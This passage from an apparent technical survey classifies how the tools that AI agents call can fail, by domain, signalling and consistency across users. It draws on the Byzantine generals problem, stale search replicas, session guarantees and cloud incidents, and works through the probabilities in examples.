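Kaynar and colleagues moved the check outside the agent. A second, stronger model monitored the agent's run for signs of trouble, and ordinary code tested whether the values in the final answer appeared in the tool outputs or followed from them. Together, these checks raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. They helped least with truncated results, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A total computed from half the rows does follow from the tool's output, so it passed the code's test. The stronger model began monitoring only after an error appeared,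 and most runs with truncated results produced no error.

### When the second answer is wrong too

Most of these remedies depend on the agent getting correct data on another try. In RITE, the repeated call returns the right value by design, so the benchmark doesn't test tools that keep returning the same wrong value, as an outdated cache would.

Zhu and colleagues varied persistence separately from the signal. Even with the more detailed prompt, the nine models recovered at these average rates:

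| | Fault occurs once | Fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| With an error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Without an error message | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Permanent faults were hard to recover from even with an error message, because the agent had to find another tool or recognize that none existed. Without an error message, the agent must first notice that something is wrong, and calling the tool again appears to confirm the wrong value.

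Tao and Yin tested this directly by corrupting later results as well as the first. They ran 1,572 trials in which each result had a 25% to 100% chance of being corrupted. In 101 of these, the agent made a fresh check and still adopted the wrong answer, and in 78 of those 101, every relevant check returned corrupted data. In a more tightly controlled test with public data, when the new evidence was correct, agents that started again were right in all 48 runs and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right in 47 of 48. When all the relevant evidence was corrupted, neither group was right in any run.

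## Consistent and inconsistent failures

The consistency axis describes whether different users see a failure differently, so it applies only when a system has at least two users. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure consistent if all users perceive the same incorrect service, and inconsistent if some perceive it differently, including when some users receive correct service. The distinction matters for detection because comparing a wrong answer with another answer exposes the error only if the two differ.

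Suppose a kettle costs $91, and two agents ask a shop's tool for the price at the same moment. If both receive $19, the failure is consistent. If one receives $19 and the other receives $29 or the correct $91, it is inconsistent.

The AADL catalog expresses the same idea with copies of an item. Procter and Feiler write vᵢ(j) for the value in the jth copy of item i. A value error is symmetric if all copies have the same value, so that vᵢ(j) = vᵢ(k) for every pair, and that value is not in Vᵢ, the set of correct values. The catalog also includes asymmetric errors of timing and omission. Engineers on a military aviation project found that data on the system's location traveled along two paths, one with a much longer computation, so the same position could arrive at different times.

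Avižienis and colleagues mention consistent failures as one of the restricted kinds of failure a designer may aim for. Two agents given the same wrong price at least make the same mistake, while agents given different prices may work against each other.

### The Byzantine generals

Inconsistent failures are also called Byzantine, after the story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Lamport later explained that he used a story because the dining philosophers puzzle had shown him how much attention a problem gets when it comes with one. The generals were Albanian until a colleague pointed out that Albanians might object.

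A commanding general orders the lieutenant generals to attack or retreat. The lieutenants can send messages to one another, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may send anything. The generals need a procedure that meets two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

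With three generals and one traitor, no such procedure exists. To see why, compare two situations:

| | Lieutenant 2 is the traitor | The commander is the traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Commander to Lieutenant 1 | attack | attack |
| Commander to Lieutenant 2 | attack | retreat |
| Lieutenant 2's report to Lieutenant 1 | "the order was retreat" | "the order was retreat" |

Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages whether the traitor is Lieutenant 2 or the commander. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must obey the order to attack. Since Lieutenant 1 can't tell the two situations apart, Lieutenant 1 must also attack if the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant must retreat if the commander orders it, whatever the other lieutenant reports. So when the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 attacks and Lieutenant 2 retreats. This violates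 the first condition because both lieutenants are loyal.

Two agents may query the same price tool, and one receives $91 while the other reports receiving $19. The first agent can't determine whether the tool returned two different prices or the other agent is misreporting what it received.

Coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so four for one traitor and seven for two. Lamport and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If 3m generals could cope with m traitors, three generals could each act out m of the 3m roles. A single traitor among the three would control only m roles, which the procedure tolerates, so three generals could cope with one traitor. The comparison above rules this out.

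With four generals, one extra round of messages is enough. Each of the three lieutenants passes the order on to the other two, then obeys the majority of the three values they hold, or retreats if there is no majority. If the commander is loyal, a traitorous lieutenant can falsify only one of these values. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three values and make the same decision. Larger groups need many more messages. With seven generals, two of them traitors, the last round alone can take 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages.

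Signatures make the problem easier because they limit how traitors can lie. Suppose the commander signs every order, and nobody can forge the signature or alter a signed order unnoticed. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, he cannot produce a signed order to retreat. If the commander is the traitor, both lieutenants end up with the same two contradictory signed orders. These prove the commander's treachery, and the lieutenants can use the same rule to choose between them. With signatures, a solution exists for any number of generals and traitors.

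An ordinary encrypted web connection doesn't give agents this advantage, because it protects a tool's response on the way to one agent but leaves no signature that the agent could show to another. Agreement also doesn't make a value correct, so the agents might all agree on $19 and be wrong. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply a meaningless value and that their procedures only ensure that everyone uses the same one.

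### Inconsistency without malice

The traitors in the story stand for faulty components, which can send conflicting information without anyone intending harm. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* describes how one of a space shuttle's four main computers began to disagree with the other three during fueling on 13 May 2008. Three seconds later, a second computer disagreed with all the others, and during troubleshooting the remaining two disagreed with each other.

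A diode had cracked in a unit that sends data to the computers, none of which was faulty. The crack weakened some of the signals, and because the computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, the least sensitive one lost data first. Four computers were enough to tolerate such a fault, but the shuttle's fault-handling software wasn't designed correctly for it.

Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, attributes a more recent incident to the same problem. On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 shut down as it landed at Taipei, and the aircraft stopped only ten meters from the end of the runway.

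Observers can get different values even from a working device. In an example from Lamport and colleagues, two processors read a clock just as it advances, so one gets the old time and the other gets the new time.

Lianza and Snook's *A Byzantine failure in the real world* describes an incident at the internet company Cloudflare that affected an API. On 2 November 2020, a network switch partly failed for six minutes. The switch connected some of the servers in a cluster that stores shared data and elects a leader. Server 1 could no longer reach the leader, server 3, but both could still reach server 2. Server 1 kept calling elections and voting for itself, while server 2 voted for server 3.

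These ties blocked all writes to the cluster. Other software then replaced two healthy main databases with their copies, and one of the replacements was overloaded for hours. The incident lasted more than six and a half hours, and at times only 75% of API requests succeeded.

Lianza and Snook called this a Byzantine fault, but according to a postscript, other engineers preferred "omission fault". Both descriptions can be right because "Byzantine" has two meanings. In the 2004 taxonomy, a failure is Byzantine if different users perceive it differently. Many researchers use the word for any arbitrary failure. Canini's lecture *Byzantine Fault Tolerance* includes conflicting information, incorrect computation and collusion between failed components. It lists software bugs, hardware failures and attacks as causes. *BFT*, by Clement, Marchetti and colleagues, also refers to "arbitrary failures".

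Cloudflare's switch failed inconsistently, because the loss of messages cut server 1 off from the leader but left server 2 connected. The failure wasn't arbitrary, because the switch didn't falsify any messages. Conversely, a tool that returns the same absurd price to everyone fails arbitrarily but consistently. The word "inconsistent" avoids confusing these two properties.

### Who observes a tool

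Applying the consistency axis to a tool requires identifying the tool's observers. These may include several agents, a program that checks an agent's work, and the person the agent works for.

**Parallel subagents.** Many products divide a task among subagents that work in parallel. *CoAgent* (2026) mentions one, Kimi Agent Swarm, that coordinates up to a hundred. For example, one subagent might book a flight to a conference while another books the hotel, with both getting the dates from the same calendar tool. If the tool returns the same wrong week to both, the bookings at least match, but if it returns the wrong week only to the hotel subagent, the traveler arrives without a room. Neither subagent's context window contains any sign of the conflict, and a coordinating agent that receives only "flight booked" and "hotel booked" can't detect it either.

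Developers often have no specification that settles whether two subagents should have seen the same thing. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) notes that nobody has formally defined consistency for memory shared by agents, and that no framework detects or classifies violations in practice. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that if nothing governs the shared data, writes from different agents can combine into a state that none of them intended.

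A checking program may call the same tool as the agent to verify the agent's answer. Suppose the tool returns a wrong price in 5% of calls, independently each time. In 4.75% of cases, only the agent's price is wrong, and the check catches the error. In another 4.75%, only the checker's price is wrong, and the checker rejects a correct answer. Both prices are wrong in only 0.25% of cases. But if the tool's failures are consistent, both prices are wrong in 5% of cases, and the check catches none of these errors.

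A mismatch therefore shows that something is wrong, but not which price is correct. Procter and Feiler credit earlier researchers with the underlying idea that a system can detect some otherwise undetectable errors if several components receive copies of an item and compare them.

An agent and its user may see different data if the user looks at a company's website while the agent uses its API. If the agent reports a hotel room for $140 and the website shows $165, the user may think the agent made up the price, or may approve the booking at $140 and then pay $165. In a real case from the ToolUniverse audit, a clinical trial's status was clear only on the website.

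One system can deliver several services, so one could count a website and an API as two services. The consistency axis applies to them only if the system's function is to provide the same information through both.

### Gray failure

Another observer is a health monitor, a program that regularly tests whether a service works. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, attribute most major breakdowns in the large cloud systems they worked with to subtle faults rather than to components that stop completely. They call these faults gray failures. A key feature is "differential observability", which means that a system's failure detectors may register no problem even when applications are affected. They recommend reducing the differences in what components detect as a failure.

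For example, a monitor might request a search tool's status page every 30 seconds. If the database behind the tool hangs, the status page still loads, but every search times out. The monitor shows a healthy service, so the tool's owner may blame the agents for the timeouts. The software that automatically switches to a backup also relies on the monitor, so it doesn't switch.

A switch at Cloudflare failed in a similar way. If it had failed completely, all its traffic would have moved to a second switch, but some of its functions kept working, so the traffic stayed. In this case, the monitoring did raise an alarm, because the switch didn't answer test messages. The problem was harder to identify from the connected servers, since each had trouble with only part of its traffic.

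A gray failure can be consistent even when the monitor receives correct service and other users do not, because the monitor may be making a different request. In the search example, the monitor requested a status page while the agents requested search results. If a search by the monitor would also have timed out, the failure is consistent for everyone who searches, and the owner should make the monitor run a real search. If the monitor's searches succeed while the agents' fail, perhaps because the monitor runs in the same data center as the tool, the failure is inconsistent, and the owner needs a monitor that connects from where the agents do.

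### One agent that calls twice

An agent may ask for the kettle's price and receive $88, then ask again to check and receive $85. The 2004 definition doesn't strictly cover this case, because a single agent counts as one user no matter how many calls it makes.

There are at least three ways to treat such a case. One can count each call as an observer, describe the failure by its persistence (as intermittent, for instance), or borrow the session guarantee from databases. A session is a series of requests by one client, and a typical guarantee is that the client never receives an older version of the data than one it has already received.

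The three treatments can lead to different results. Suppose the kettle cost $85 until Monday, $88 from Monday to Wednesday, and $91 since then. On Friday, an agent asks for the current price three times within a few seconds.

| Prices returned | Each call as an observer | Persistence | Session guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $88, $88, $88 | consistent | fails on every call | kept |
| $85, $88, $91 | inconsistent | stops after two calls | kept |
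| $91, $85, $91 | inconsistent | comes and goes | broken |
| $88, $85, $88 | inconsistent | fails on every call | broken |

Counting each call as an observer makes sense from the tool's side, because many tools can't tell whether two calls come from one agent or two. It works best for calls that an agent sends in parallel, because their order has no meaning. For successive calls it loses information, since the last three rows get the same label although the agent ends up with the correct price in two of them. It would also label a single timeout followed by a correct answer an inconsistent failure, along with almost any other failure that a retry fixes.

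This treatment also does not clearly distinguish one agent from several. An agent that receives three different prices can compare them in its context window, but three subagents that receive one price each cannot compare them unless they communicate.

Persistence is more useful for deciding whether to call the tool again. Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" to describe faults rather than failures, covering transient physical faults and software faults that are hard to reproduce, such as those that appear only under heavy load. They conclude that a fault is not intermittent if the error recurs on a retry. But persistence doesn't capture contradictions. The tool fails on every call in both the first and last rows of the table, but the agent has a reason to be suspicious only in the last.

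An intermittent failure can also have a permanent cause. For example, if a pricing tool has two copies of its data, one of them permanently out of date, and reads from a copy chosen at random, it will return the wrong price only some of the time.

The AADL catalog has more precise terms for a series of values. Procter and Feiler distinguish errors that follow some distribution from "jittery" ones that don't, a distinction they call consistency, although it has nothing to do with the number of users. The catalog also has an error type for successive values that are implausibly far apart. If C is the largest change one would expect, the condition is

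|vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁| > C.

With C = $5, an agent would flag the drop from $91 to $85 in the third row but not the drop from $88 to $85 in the fourth. A real $6 discount would cause a false alarm.

A session guarantee takes order into account. An agent that knows the version of each answer can tell that the second price in the last row is older than the first, even without knowing the current price. *S-Bus* (2026), a system that coordinates agents' access to shared data, enforces a related ordering on what each session reads.

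However, a service can meet this guarantee and still be wrong every time, as in the first row. The guarantee applies to each session separately, so two subagents with their own sessions may still receive different prices. If a tool's specification doesn't include the guarantee, returning an older price after a newer one doesn't violate the specification, but it is still a failure if the tool's function is to report the current price.

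It is probably most practical to reserve "inconsistent failure" for failures that differ between users or between parallel calls. For successive calls by one agent, one can record how persistent the failure is and whether any call returned older data than a previous call.

### When different answers are both correct

Two users can receive different answers without any failure. A shop may offer members a lower price, and a personnel tool may show a manager 40 employees but show a team leader only the 12 on their team. The world may also change between two calls, for example when somebody buys the last seat on a flight. A tool that draws a random sample of customer reviews should return different reviews each time.

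Changes in the world cause particular trouble for agents that share files. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) compares the tool results in an agent's context window to cached copies of the world. If one subagent reads a file and another then edits it, the first has an outdated copy, even though the tool returned the correct contents. CoAgent describes two agents that changed the configuration of the same computer cluster in parallel and left it in a state they could not have produced by working one after the other. In such a case, the tools may have worked correctly, and the failure is in how the agents coordinated.

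*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) introduces a remedy called STORM. An agent may write to a file only if that file and the other files its work depends on have not changed since the agent last read them. Otherwise it has to start again from the current version. On Commit0-Lite, a programming benchmark, STORM had an average pass rate of 82.5%, compared with 66.4% for a single agent and 63.8% for agents that worked on separate copies and merged them afterwards.

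One can separate legitimate differences from inconsistent failures by comparing answers to the same query, for the same identity, at the same time. Identity here means everything about the requester that can legitimately affect the answer, such as their account, permissions and location. Two subagents that use the same account from the same place are separate observers but share one identity.

Let V(q, u, t) be the set of correct answers to query q for identity u at time t. If two observers receive answers a and b under these fixed conditions, there are three possible outcomes:

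- If a and b are both in V, the service is correct, even if they differ.
- If a = b and the answer is not in V, the failure is consistent.
- If a ≠ b and at least one is not in V, the failure is inconsistent.

Comparing two observers' answers can reveal a failure even to someone who doesn't know the correct answer. An account has only one correct balance, so if the observers receive different balances, at least one is wrong. If a share price has a tolerance of five cents either way, two answers more than ten cents apart can't both be correct. Two random samples of reviews, however, can differ even when both are correct.

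Test conditions can be hard to keep fixed. Two queries that look identical may use different defaults for language or the number of results. A shop may guess a visitor's location from their network address, or randomly assign visitors to groups that see different prices. A tester should therefore specify every setting in the request, use the same account and network, and repeat the request to see how much the answers vary for a single observer.

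Time is harder to control, since two calls rarely reach a tool at the same moment. One solution is to alternate between observers. If observer A receives $91, B then receives $88, and A receives $91 again, all within a few seconds, the difference is legitimate only if the price changed twice in that time. This is implausible for a kettle but not for a share, so for a share it is better to request the price at a fixed past moment, such as yesterday's close.

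Even a perfectly controlled consistency test can miss a failure caused by using the wrong identity. Suppose an agent uses a tool to look up what its owner would pay for a laptop, but the tool is logged in to the agent developer's business account. Every observer who uses the tool gets the same business price, so the test shows no inconsistency. Returning that price is still a content failure if the tool is supposed to report the owner's price.

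## A search API that gives different stale answers to different calls

Suppose a search service keeps a copy of its index on each of three servers and sends each call to one of them at random. One copy is current, one is an hour behind and one is a day behind. An agent uses the service to look for recalls of a child's car seat. The manufacturer recalled the 2025 model eight hours ago and the 2024 model half an hour ago.

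| Copy | Recalls found | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 2024 and 2025 models | yes |
| One hour behind | 2025 model | no |
| One day behind | none | no |

Services keep several copies of their data, or replicas, so that they can handle more calls and survive the loss of a server. Replica lag is the time by which a copy trails the latest data. Many such services promise only eventual consistency, which means that if updates stop, all the copies will eventually hold the same data. This requires every update to reach every copy and all copies to apply conflicting updates in the same order. The promise sets no deadline, so a copy can stay a day behind forever without breaking it.

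Services commonly spread calls over several copies. Elasticsearch, a widely used search program, sends calls to its copies in rotation. According to Elastic's *Getting consistent scoring*, a user who runs the same query twice in a row will therefore probably reach different copies. If nobody else were using the service, strict rotation would always send successive calls to different copies. On a busy service, other people's calls come in between, so it is reasonable to model each call as going to a random copy.

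### The car-seat search on the three axes

The two wrong answers are content failures because they are stale, although the replica lag that caused them is a timing failure inside the service. The failures are also unsignaled, because nothing in the response shows which replica it came from. Both labels apply however many agents call, but the consistency label depends on which agents call and which replicas they reach.

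If two agents call once each at the same moment, there are nine equally likely outcomes:

| | B reaches current copy | B reaches hour-old copy | B reaches day-old copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A reaches current copy** | both correct | inconsistent failure | inconsistent failure |
| **A reaches hour-old copy** | inconsistent failure | consistent failure | inconsistent failure |
| **A reaches day-old copy** | inconsistent failure | inconsistent failure | consistent failure |

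The failure is inconsistent with probability 6/9, consistent with probability 2/9, and absent with probability 1/9, when both agents get the correct answer. In two of the six inconsistent outcomes, the agents get different wrong answers.

These labels describe what two particular agents received. The failure is certain to be inconsistent across thousands of callers, but a tester who compares only two calls has a 2/9 chance of recording a consistent failure. With five calls, the chance that all of them reach the same copy is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or about 1.2%.

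An agent that calls twice has the same nine possible outcomes, with A as its first call and B as its second. For a single user, persistence and order are more useful to record than consistency. Both calls fail in four of the nine outcomes, and exactly one fails in four others. The second answer is older than the first with probability 1/3. Getting the older answer second can be worse than getting it alone, because an agent that reads about two recalls and then finds none may conclude that the manufacturer has withdrawn them.

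### When two calls agree

A single call returns a stale answer with probability 2/3. A cautious agent might repeat the search and trust the answer if it gets the same one again. The two calls agree if they reach the same copy, which happens with probability 1/3. But that copy is equally likely to be any of the three, and two of them are stale, so an agreed answer is still stale with probability 2/3. Agreement is therefore no evidence that the answer is current, although it may well make the agent more confident.

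Making more calls doesn't help either, because even if ten in a row return the same answer, each copy is equally likely to have produced all ten.

Agreement is useful only if the service sends more calls to the current copy than to the others. Let p be the current copy's share of calls, and q₁ and q₂ the shares of the two stale copies. Then

P(stale | two calls agree) = (q₁² + q₂²) / (p² + q₁² + q₂²).

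If the current copy takes 80% of calls and the two stale copies take 10% each, this is 0.02 / 0.66, or about 3%. In the table, the stale copies split the remaining calls equally.

| Calls that reach the current copy | Single answer is stale | Two calls agree | Agreed answer is stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 36% | 89% |
| 33% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 33% |
| 80% | 20% | 66% | 3% |

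In the first row, an answer is more likely to be stale if a second call confirms it. An agent usually doesn't know how a service distributes its calls, so it can't tell which row applies.

The formula also assumes that the three copies give three different answers. If the manufacturer had announced both recalls half an hour ago, the two stale copies would both show none. With random routing, two calls would then agree with probability 5/9, and 80% of agreed answers would be wrong, compared with 67% of single answers. If both recalls were eight hours old, the hour-old copy would be correct too, and only 20% of agreed answers would be wrong. Repeating a search is therefore most misleading just after something has changed.

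### When two calls disagree

If two calls return different lists of recalls, the agent can tell that something is wrong but not which list is right. In a third of disagreements, neither list is right, because one came from the hour-old copy and the other from the day-old copy.

A majority vote doesn't solve this. Three calls to randomly chosen copies produce a majority in 7/9 of cases, and that majority is stale 2/3 of the time, as often as a single call. If the current copy takes 80% of calls, three calls produce a majority 95% of the time, and about 6% of those majorities are stale. Voting therefore helps only when most calls already return the current answer.

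If each result includes the version of the index it came from, the agent can keep the newest. Its answer is then stale only if every call reached a stale copy. With random routing, the probability of this is 44% after two calls, 30% after three and 4% after eight. If the current copy receives 80% of calls, the probability falls to 4% after two.

### Merging search results

There is only one correct list of recalls, but the goal of many searches is to find as many relevant items as possible. For those searches, an agent can combine the results of several calls, since an item that appears in any of them exists or recently did.

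In *Forgetful by Design?*, Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025) used YouTube's search API to look for videos about ChatGPT from a single day. The first search found 456 videos, and ten searches in a row found 773 between them.

In their main study, they ran eleven queries every week for six months. One comparison used three searches, run a week apart, for videos published in the same week of May 2024. For "Mukbang", a genre in which people film themselves eating, the first search returned 2,407 videos. The second returned only 775 of these, along with 1,510 new ones, and the third added another 1,437.

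The overlap gives a rough idea of how much a single search misses. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Applied to the first two Mukbang searches, the same method gives

2,407 × 2,285 / 775 ≈ 7,100 videos,

about three times as many as either search returned. The method assumes that every video is equally likely to turn up. If some videos turn up more readily than others, which seems likely, the true number is higher.

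*I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That* (Efstratiou, 2025) reports similar instability in searches for videos about past events. The study covered six topics, from the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 to the 2024 Grammy Awards, and repeated the same queries 16 times over 12 weeks. For the least stable topics, the Jaccard similarity between the first and later collections (the number of videos in both divided by the number in at least one) fell to about 0.3. At 0.3, two collections of equal size share 46% of their videos.

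Deletions can't explain the difference, because later collections also contained old videos that earlier ones had missed. The API's limit of 50 videos per page can't explain it either, because Efstratiou made a separate query for each hour of the study period and no query returned more than 31 videos. Requests for particular videos by ID gave stable results, which suggests that the search omitted videos that were still available.

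Nobody outside YouTube can determine the cause for certain, but lagging copies are probably not the main one, since a copy that is a day behind would still contain videos from 2012. Efstratiou found that a video in one collection was likely to be in the next, so the results changed gradually, and suspects that the API draws a sample based on how popular a topic was at the time. But some results change faster. *Watching Popular Musicians Learn by Ear* (2024) reports that dozens of videos disappeared from the results between queries only minutes apart, on both the API and the website.

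Whether these are failures is also debatable. YouTube tells users that their results may differ from other people's because search can take their viewing history into account. If the purpose of search is to suggest some good videos, two different lists can both be correct. Rieder and colleagues judge the API by whether it meets researchers' need to find all the videos on a topic, and by that standard it fails.

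Merging the results of repeated searches fixes only part of this failure. Rieder and colleagues also searched for videos from the month before the European Parliament election of June 2024. They found 2,105 relevant videos the day after the election, 1,246 five weeks later and 500 after ten weeks. Five of the ten most-viewed videos from the first search disappeared from later results, although all ten were still on YouTube. An agent that searches ten times today can recover videos that some searches omit at random, but not videos that every search now omits.

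### Always the same copy

Users find it annoying when results change from one call to the next, so some services route each caller to the same copy of the data every time. In an older guide to Elasticsearch, Elastic explains that the caller can send a fixed string with each query, such as a session ID or user name, and queries with the same string always go to the same copy. Elastic notes that this can help with "jumping values", which occur when copies have loaded new data at different times.

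In the car-seat search, the values would stop changing between calls but would be no more accurate. An agent assigned to the day-old copy finds no recalls however often it searches. The table assumes that the service assigns each agent to a copy at random.

| | New copy for each call | Fixed copy for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| One call is stale | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| One agent's two calls disagree | 2/3 | never |
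| One agent's two calls are both stale | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| Two agents disagree | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The inconsistent failure now looks consistent to the agent, which no longer sees the contradiction that might have made it suspicious. The failure is also more persistent, because it recurs on every call until the copy catches up. Only a comparison with another agent can expose it, and even that won't work if the service assigns copies by account and both agents share an account, as subagents often do.

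Elastic's better reason for recommending fixed routing is that copies with identical documents can rank them differently. A document's score depends partly on how rare the search term is in the index. Deleted documents still affect this calculation until a copy clears them out, and copies do that at different times. In a forum thread called *Different scores on replicas with the same documents*, a user with four copies reported four scores for the same document, from 10.93 to 11.19. That 2.4% difference can reverse the order of two documents with similar scores, and an agent that reads only the first ten results may then see one and miss the other.

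None of these copies has to be stale, and either order may be acceptable. Fixed routing is a reasonable remedy here because it removes an arbitrary difference without hiding a correct answer. It doesn't always work; in *Elasticsearch Scoring Inconsistency*, another user reported that scores for large result sets kept changing despite a fixed routing value.

The best way to find out whether copies are the cause is to query each one separately. In *Different results because of replicas*, a user kept getting one of two result lists. Sending the query to the primary copy produced one list, and sending it to the replica produced the other, although both copies held the same number of documents. Agents can seldom do this, since most tools don't let them choose a copy.

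### What session guarantees would rule out

Fixed routing is a simple way to provide session guarantees, which keep each client's view consistent with what that client has already read and written, even if some copies of the data are out of date. Database researchers defined four of these guarantees in 1994 for systems whose copies may differ.

| Guarantee | What it rules out in the car-seat search |
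|---|---|
| Monotonic reads | An agent finds two recalls, then searches again and finds one or none |
| Read your writes | The manufacturer's agent publishes a recall, then searches and doesn't find it |
| Writes follow reads | An agent reads a recall and posts a comment on it, and a copy has the comment but not the recall |
| Monotonic writes | The manufacturer publishes a recall and then a correction, and a copy applies the correction first |

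To enforce the guarantees, client-side software can record which updates the session has read or written. Before each call, it checks whether a copy includes the updates that call needs. If not, it tries other copies, and if none qualifies, it reports that it can't keep the guarantee. Suppose the server holding the current copy crashes after an agent has read from it. The agent's next search would return an older answer with no warning, but under the guarantee it returns an error instead. This replaces an unsignaled failure with a signaled one, but makes the service less available.

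Monotonic reads would prevent the 1/3 of cases in which the second answer is older than the first. How much this improves accuracy depends on how the service does it. If it picks at random among the copies at least as recent as the last one read, the second answer is stale with probability

(1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 7/18, or 39%.

The three terms correspond to first calls that reached the current, hour-old and day-old copies. An agent that gets two different answers can now trust the second more, because it must be newer. But a service that always sends the agent to the day-old copy also satisfies the guarantee, and then the second answer is as likely to be stale as the first.

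Jepsen's *Monotonic Reads* specifies that the guarantee covers only reads by the same process, so it doesn't help two agents that call once each. The first agent could pass the version it read to the second, which could then require a copy at least as recent. This works only if they call one after the other, so subagents that search in parallel can't use it.

Read-your-writes matters to the manufacturer's agent, which publishes the recall and then searches to confirm that the notice is there, but it makes no difference to an agent that only searches. With random routing, the search misses the notice two times out of three, and the agent may publish it again. Mansoor and colleagues simulated this kind of delayed visibility. Under the guarantee, only the current copy can answer the agent's searches for the first hour after publication, so those searches also include everyone else's latest updates.

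Whether fixed routing lets a client read its own writes depends on where the service records new data. The database company ClickHouse suggests a form of fixed routing in its *replica aware routing*. The client sends a write with a routing value and uses the same value for later reads, so both reach the same copy. The client can then read its own write even if the other copies are behind, but its copy may not yet have the writes that other clients sent elsewhere.

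The last two guarantees prevent confusing combinations of answers, such as a comment on a recall that doesn't appear to exist, but they don't make any answer more current.

### A flag for incomplete results

Even under session guarantees, a stale answer can arrive without a warning. GitHub added a warning to its search API for a similar problem, incomplete results. If a query exceeds GitHub's time limit, the API returns the matches found up to that point. Two agents that run the same query can therefore get different lists if only one call is cut short.

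GitHub's *Understanding search results and potential timeouts* (2014) announced that the API would report these timeouts. According to GitHub's documentation, the API now sets a field named incomplete_results to true when a query runs out of time. The agent with the shorter list can see that its result may be incomplete and repeat or narrow the search. GitHub points out that the field can be true even when no matches are missing, because the unsearched data may contain none.

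A service with lagging copies could add a similar flag whenever it answers from a copy more than, say, ten minutes behind. It should measure the lag from when the copy last checked for updates, not from when it last received one, because a copy that had nothing new to receive isn't stale. The agent could then repeat the search until it got a result without the flag. With random routing, that would take three calls on average, or 1.25 if the current copy handled 80% of calls. With fixed routing, an agent assigned to a stale copy would get the flag every time, so the service should also let callers switch to another copy.

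### Faults that reach only some of a model's users

An agent may also use another language model as a tool, for example to summarize documents. The provider runs that model on many servers, and a fault on some of them can produce wrong output for only some calls, much as a lagging copy does.

Anthropic had such faults in August and September 2025. Its public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), describes the first, a bug that degraded responses to a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests between 5 August and 4 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's later analysis. A routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, a misconfiguration corrupted the output of some servers, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The symptoms and their frequency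 differed between types of hardware, and users' reports didn't indicate a single cause.

These were unsignaled content failures, and they were inconsistent because many users received normal service at the same time. They are harder to detect than a stale list of recalls because a language model can answer the same request differently, for example by giving two different summaries of a document, even when nothing is wrong. A tester therefore has to compare success rates.

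Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of test tasks on a healthy server and 50% on a faulty one. If 16% of requests reach a faulty server, the overall rate falls to 83.6%. A tester would need about 435 tasks before the fault and 435 during it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. At other times, when the fault reached fewer requests, the tester would have needed many more tasks.

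Reports can also look inconsistent even when each underlying failure is regular. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new series of complaints to three changes in the company's coding agent and related products. The first, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort. The second, on 26 March, was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn. The third, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced coding quality.

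Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". The second bug, for example, occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so two users who compared their results without knowing this might have blamed chance. Anthropic's staff and tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, partly because a separate change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic says that user feedback, including specific, reproducible examples, made it possible to find the causes.

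## The axes combined: classes of tool failure, how often they are reported, and what each calls for

Domain, detectability and consistency each have two main values, so they combine into eight classes of failure. Suppose a tool reports the current level of a river, and its callers need an answer within a minute.

| Domain | Signal | Consistency | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | signaled | consistent | All callers get yesterday's level, with a warning that the sensor is offline |
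| Content | signaled | inconsistent | Some callers get yesterday's level with that warning, and others get the current level |
| Content | unsignaled | consistent | All callers get yesterday's level, with no warning or date |
| Content | unsignaled | inconsistent | Some callers get yesterday's level with no warning, and others get the current level |
| Timing | signaled | consistent | The tool tells all callers that the answer will take five minutes, and it does |
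| Timing | signaled | inconsistent | Callers on one server get that notice and wait, while others get the level at once |
| Timing | unsignaled | consistent | All callers wait five minutes for the correct level and hear nothing in the meantime |
| Timing | unsignaled | inconsistent | Some callers wait five minutes without notice, while others get the level at once |

Halts and erratic failures involve both domains, so a complete table would have twelve rows. If a tool has only one user, the consistency axis doesn't apply and the eight classes become four. A false alarm has no row because the river level is correct and only the warning is wrong.

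### Whether the axes are independent

The axes are not fully independent, because silence is hard to combine with a signal. A tool that sends an error message is no longer silent, so the warning has to come at another time or by another route. For example, the river tool might add a note to its Monday responses that it will be offline on Tuesday night. If an agent then calls on Tuesday night and gets no response, the failure is signaled. A separate status page counts as a signal only if it is part of the service the agent receives, since Avižienis and colleagues locate signaling at the service interface. Anyone who classifies failures from single responses will never record a signaled silence, because the warning comes separately.

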